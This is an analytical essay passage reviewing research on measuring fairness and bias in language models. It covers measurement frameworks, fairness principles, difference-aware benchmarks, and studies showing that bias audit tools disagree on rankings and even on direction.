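An institution can still check its own use of a model. If a college has a language model sort applications into "admit" and "reject", it can calculate selection rates and, once it knows how its students perform, predictive values. Gallegos and colleagues accept that the traditional criteria apply unchanged to such tasks. The argument therefore applies to certifying a whole model as fair, not to testing it for a particular job. In 1973 Linn said much the same about tests, and Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluations for specific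 contexts.

Their case against unawareness also depends on how they define it. They require that the model has not learned from sensitive information, which is hopeless for a system trained on the internet. Gallegos and colleagues require only that the output stay the same when group terms are removed from the input, which an auditor can check. Passing that check would be weak evidence of unawareness, though, since models can often guess a writer's age, location or gender from the rest of the text.

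Anthis and colleagues go too far in claiming that real systems cannot meet several group criteria together, even approximately. Bell and colleagues had already found many models that approximately met several criteria on real data. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically, and they leave open how far a language model could partly satisfy the criteria.

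### Four steps from an idea to a number

If the older formulas don't fit a task, researchers need some way to build a measure that does. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, adapted a four-level scheme from political science. It develops the distinction between a construct and its operationalisation by adding a stage between them. Their main example is text that demeans social groups:

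1. The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. Researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and decide to count comparisons with animals, objects or diseases.
3. The instrument is the procedure for counting, including who reads the texts and what instructions they get.
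4. The measurements are the resulting numbers. A text that compares older people to animals twice and to a disease once scores 3.

People without technical training can most easily object to the second step. A disabled person might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", a common way of demeaning them. Someone else might object to adding up the comparisons, since three mild ones would then count for more than a single vicious one.

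Wallach and colleagues complain that researchers often skip this step. They criticise two widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test items), StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both move almost directly from a general definition of a stereotype to sentences collected from paid online workers, who had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. A related weakness is that the CrowS-Pairs scoring rule treats a model as ideal if the model prefers the more stereotyped sentence in half of the pairs. With 50 pairs about women and 50 about old people, a model could reach that figure by preferring the stereotype in every pair about women and in none about old people.

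The third step has also changed, because researchers increasingly use a second language model to do the rating. They usually justify this by showing that its ratings correlate with human ones. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that the human ratings are often inconsistent themselves. They looked at three studies that tested model judges against the same set of human ratings of summaries. In one, the judge was given the original definition of "fluency", in another a new definition, and in the third none. The rating scales ranged from three points to a hundred.

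### A janitor and an office worker

Two teams can follow all four steps and still define fairness differently, because the scheme doesn't specify the content of the second step. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) try to supply some in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*. They extend a model of equal opportunity that Heidari and other colleagues built for predictions in 2019, and call their principle fair equality of chances. The 2019 model distinguished effort from circumstances. The new one instead distinguishes "morally decisive" factors, which can include needs and rights, from "morally arbitrary" ones. People who are alike in the decisive factors should have the same prospects, regardless of the arbitrary ones. Anyone who designs a metric has to name the benefit or harm and both kinds of factor.

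Truong and colleagues give the example of an existing metric that uses psychologists' ratings of the emotions in words. A researcher asks a model for a story about a day in the life of a janitor, then for one about an office worker. The model portrays the janitor as miserable and exhausted, and the office worker as relaxed and confident. Truong and colleagues identify the harm as a negative portrayal and the arbitrary factor as occupation. The metric has no decisive factors, so it requires equally cheerful stories for every occupation. They object that real differences in pay, hours or working conditions might justify a difference in mood.

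In the following invented results, the model writes 100 stories about each occupation, and shift length is the decisive factor.

| | Exhausted, among long shifts | Exhausted, among short shifts | Exhausted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janitors | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 60 of 100 |
| Office workers | 14 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 30 of 100 |

Janitors are exhausted twice as often, but the rates are equal among people with the same shift (70 per cent for one shift and 20 per cent for the other), so the model satisfies the principle. But the model generated the shifts as well as the moods, and giving janitors long hours may itself be the stereotype. A college applicant's school record, by contrast, exists before the college makes its decision. A better test would state the shift in the request and change only the occupation. Truong and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons of this kind.

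### When different treatment is correct

In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, apparently because it applied a rule about diversity where the rule made no sense. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, blame such failures on the assumption that fairness always means treating groups alike. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 relied on this assumption, so a model could score perfectly on them by ignoring group differences.

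They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions. Four of the benchmarks are about facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a country, or whether American law lets a synagogue consider only Reform Jews for executive director (it does). The other four require value judgements, such as which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful.

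Two measures summarise the answers. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the second 1,000. A model that gets 600 right in the first half and wrongly distinguishes 200 times in the second scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 (600/800) for contextual awareness. Neither measure separates a model that says "no difference" too often from one that picks the wrong group, although the second mistake could be much worse.

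Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older benchmarks, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to say that neither sex was.

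The factual benchmarks provide stronger evidence, since a model that gets the law wrong is mistaken under any view of fairness. A low score on the other benchmarks may only mean that a model disagrees with the researchers, for example about whether an occupation should make more effort to recruit Black Americans. Hunter and Schmidt's qualified individualists, who wanted selectors to ignore race even if that made selection less accurate, would reject that benchmark's answers. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to pick the benchmarks whose values they share, and generally not to average scores across benchmarks.

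### Definitions multiply again

Definitions have multiplied in this literature as they did earlier, but faster. Truong and colleagues refer to hundreds of fairness benchmarks, and critics of the existing measures, including Wang and colleagues, have added new ones. Duplicate measures are also harder to find. Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's criteria all use counts from one confusion matrix, so a few lines of algebra show where they agree or conflict. No such algebra relates the cosine of two embeddings to the sentiment of a generated story about a janitor, so researchers have to run the measures on the same models and compare the results.

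Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, applied ten tools for measuring gender bias about occupations to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. On two of the tools, the models almost always gave the neutral answer, so those tools had become nearly useless for comparing them. The other eight agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07.

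The tools even disagreed about direction. In the table, a positive score favours men or fits the stereotype, and a negative score favours women.

| Tool | What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | describes an imaginary person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | decides whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | rates opinions about work | +0.19 |
| Hiring probe | chooses between two equal candidates | −0.37 |
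| BiasLab | agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

Models tended to follow stereotypes when writing freely but to favour women when they had to choose. The pattern was similar for social class, and models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. An employer that used a model both to write job advertisements and to shortlist applicants might therefore need to correct opposite biases in the two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 was left out of the ranking because it refused to choose between candidates on the basis of their names, which was arguably the right response.

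Guey and colleagues conclude that the tools measure different things. The opposite directions are better evidence for this than the rankings, because each tool had only 12 to 40 questions and most gave such unstable results that two could disagree even if they measured the same thing. When the researchers added six weaker models, whose differences should have been easier to detect, some tools became more reliable, but their rankings still did not agree. That check did not include the two most reliable tools.

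Their claim that all eight tools detect bias is less well supported. For each tool, they averaged the absolute values of the models' scores, which gives a result above zero even for models with no bias. A model that answered each of the 12 hiring questions by coin toss would have an average absolute score of about 0.23. One tool counts as detecting bias with an average of 0.04, although its signed scores average zero across the models. The evidence is stronger for the five tools in the table, because their scores kept the same direction in at least 95 per cent of resamples.

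More data can reduce the role of chance in a result, but it can't settle which definition of fairness to use. For *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) collected 1.9 billion data points on how models treat named politicians, countries and companies. Models favoured left-wing politicians and wealthy Western countries, and rated defence and pharmaceutical firms lower. Training models to follow instructions reduced these tendencies, while making models larger increased them. With so much data, chance is unlikely to explain the broad patterns. But whether a lower rating for an arms manufacturer is unfair depends on whether making weapons is a good reason for it, or, in Truong and colleagues' terms, whether a company's business is a morally decisive factor.
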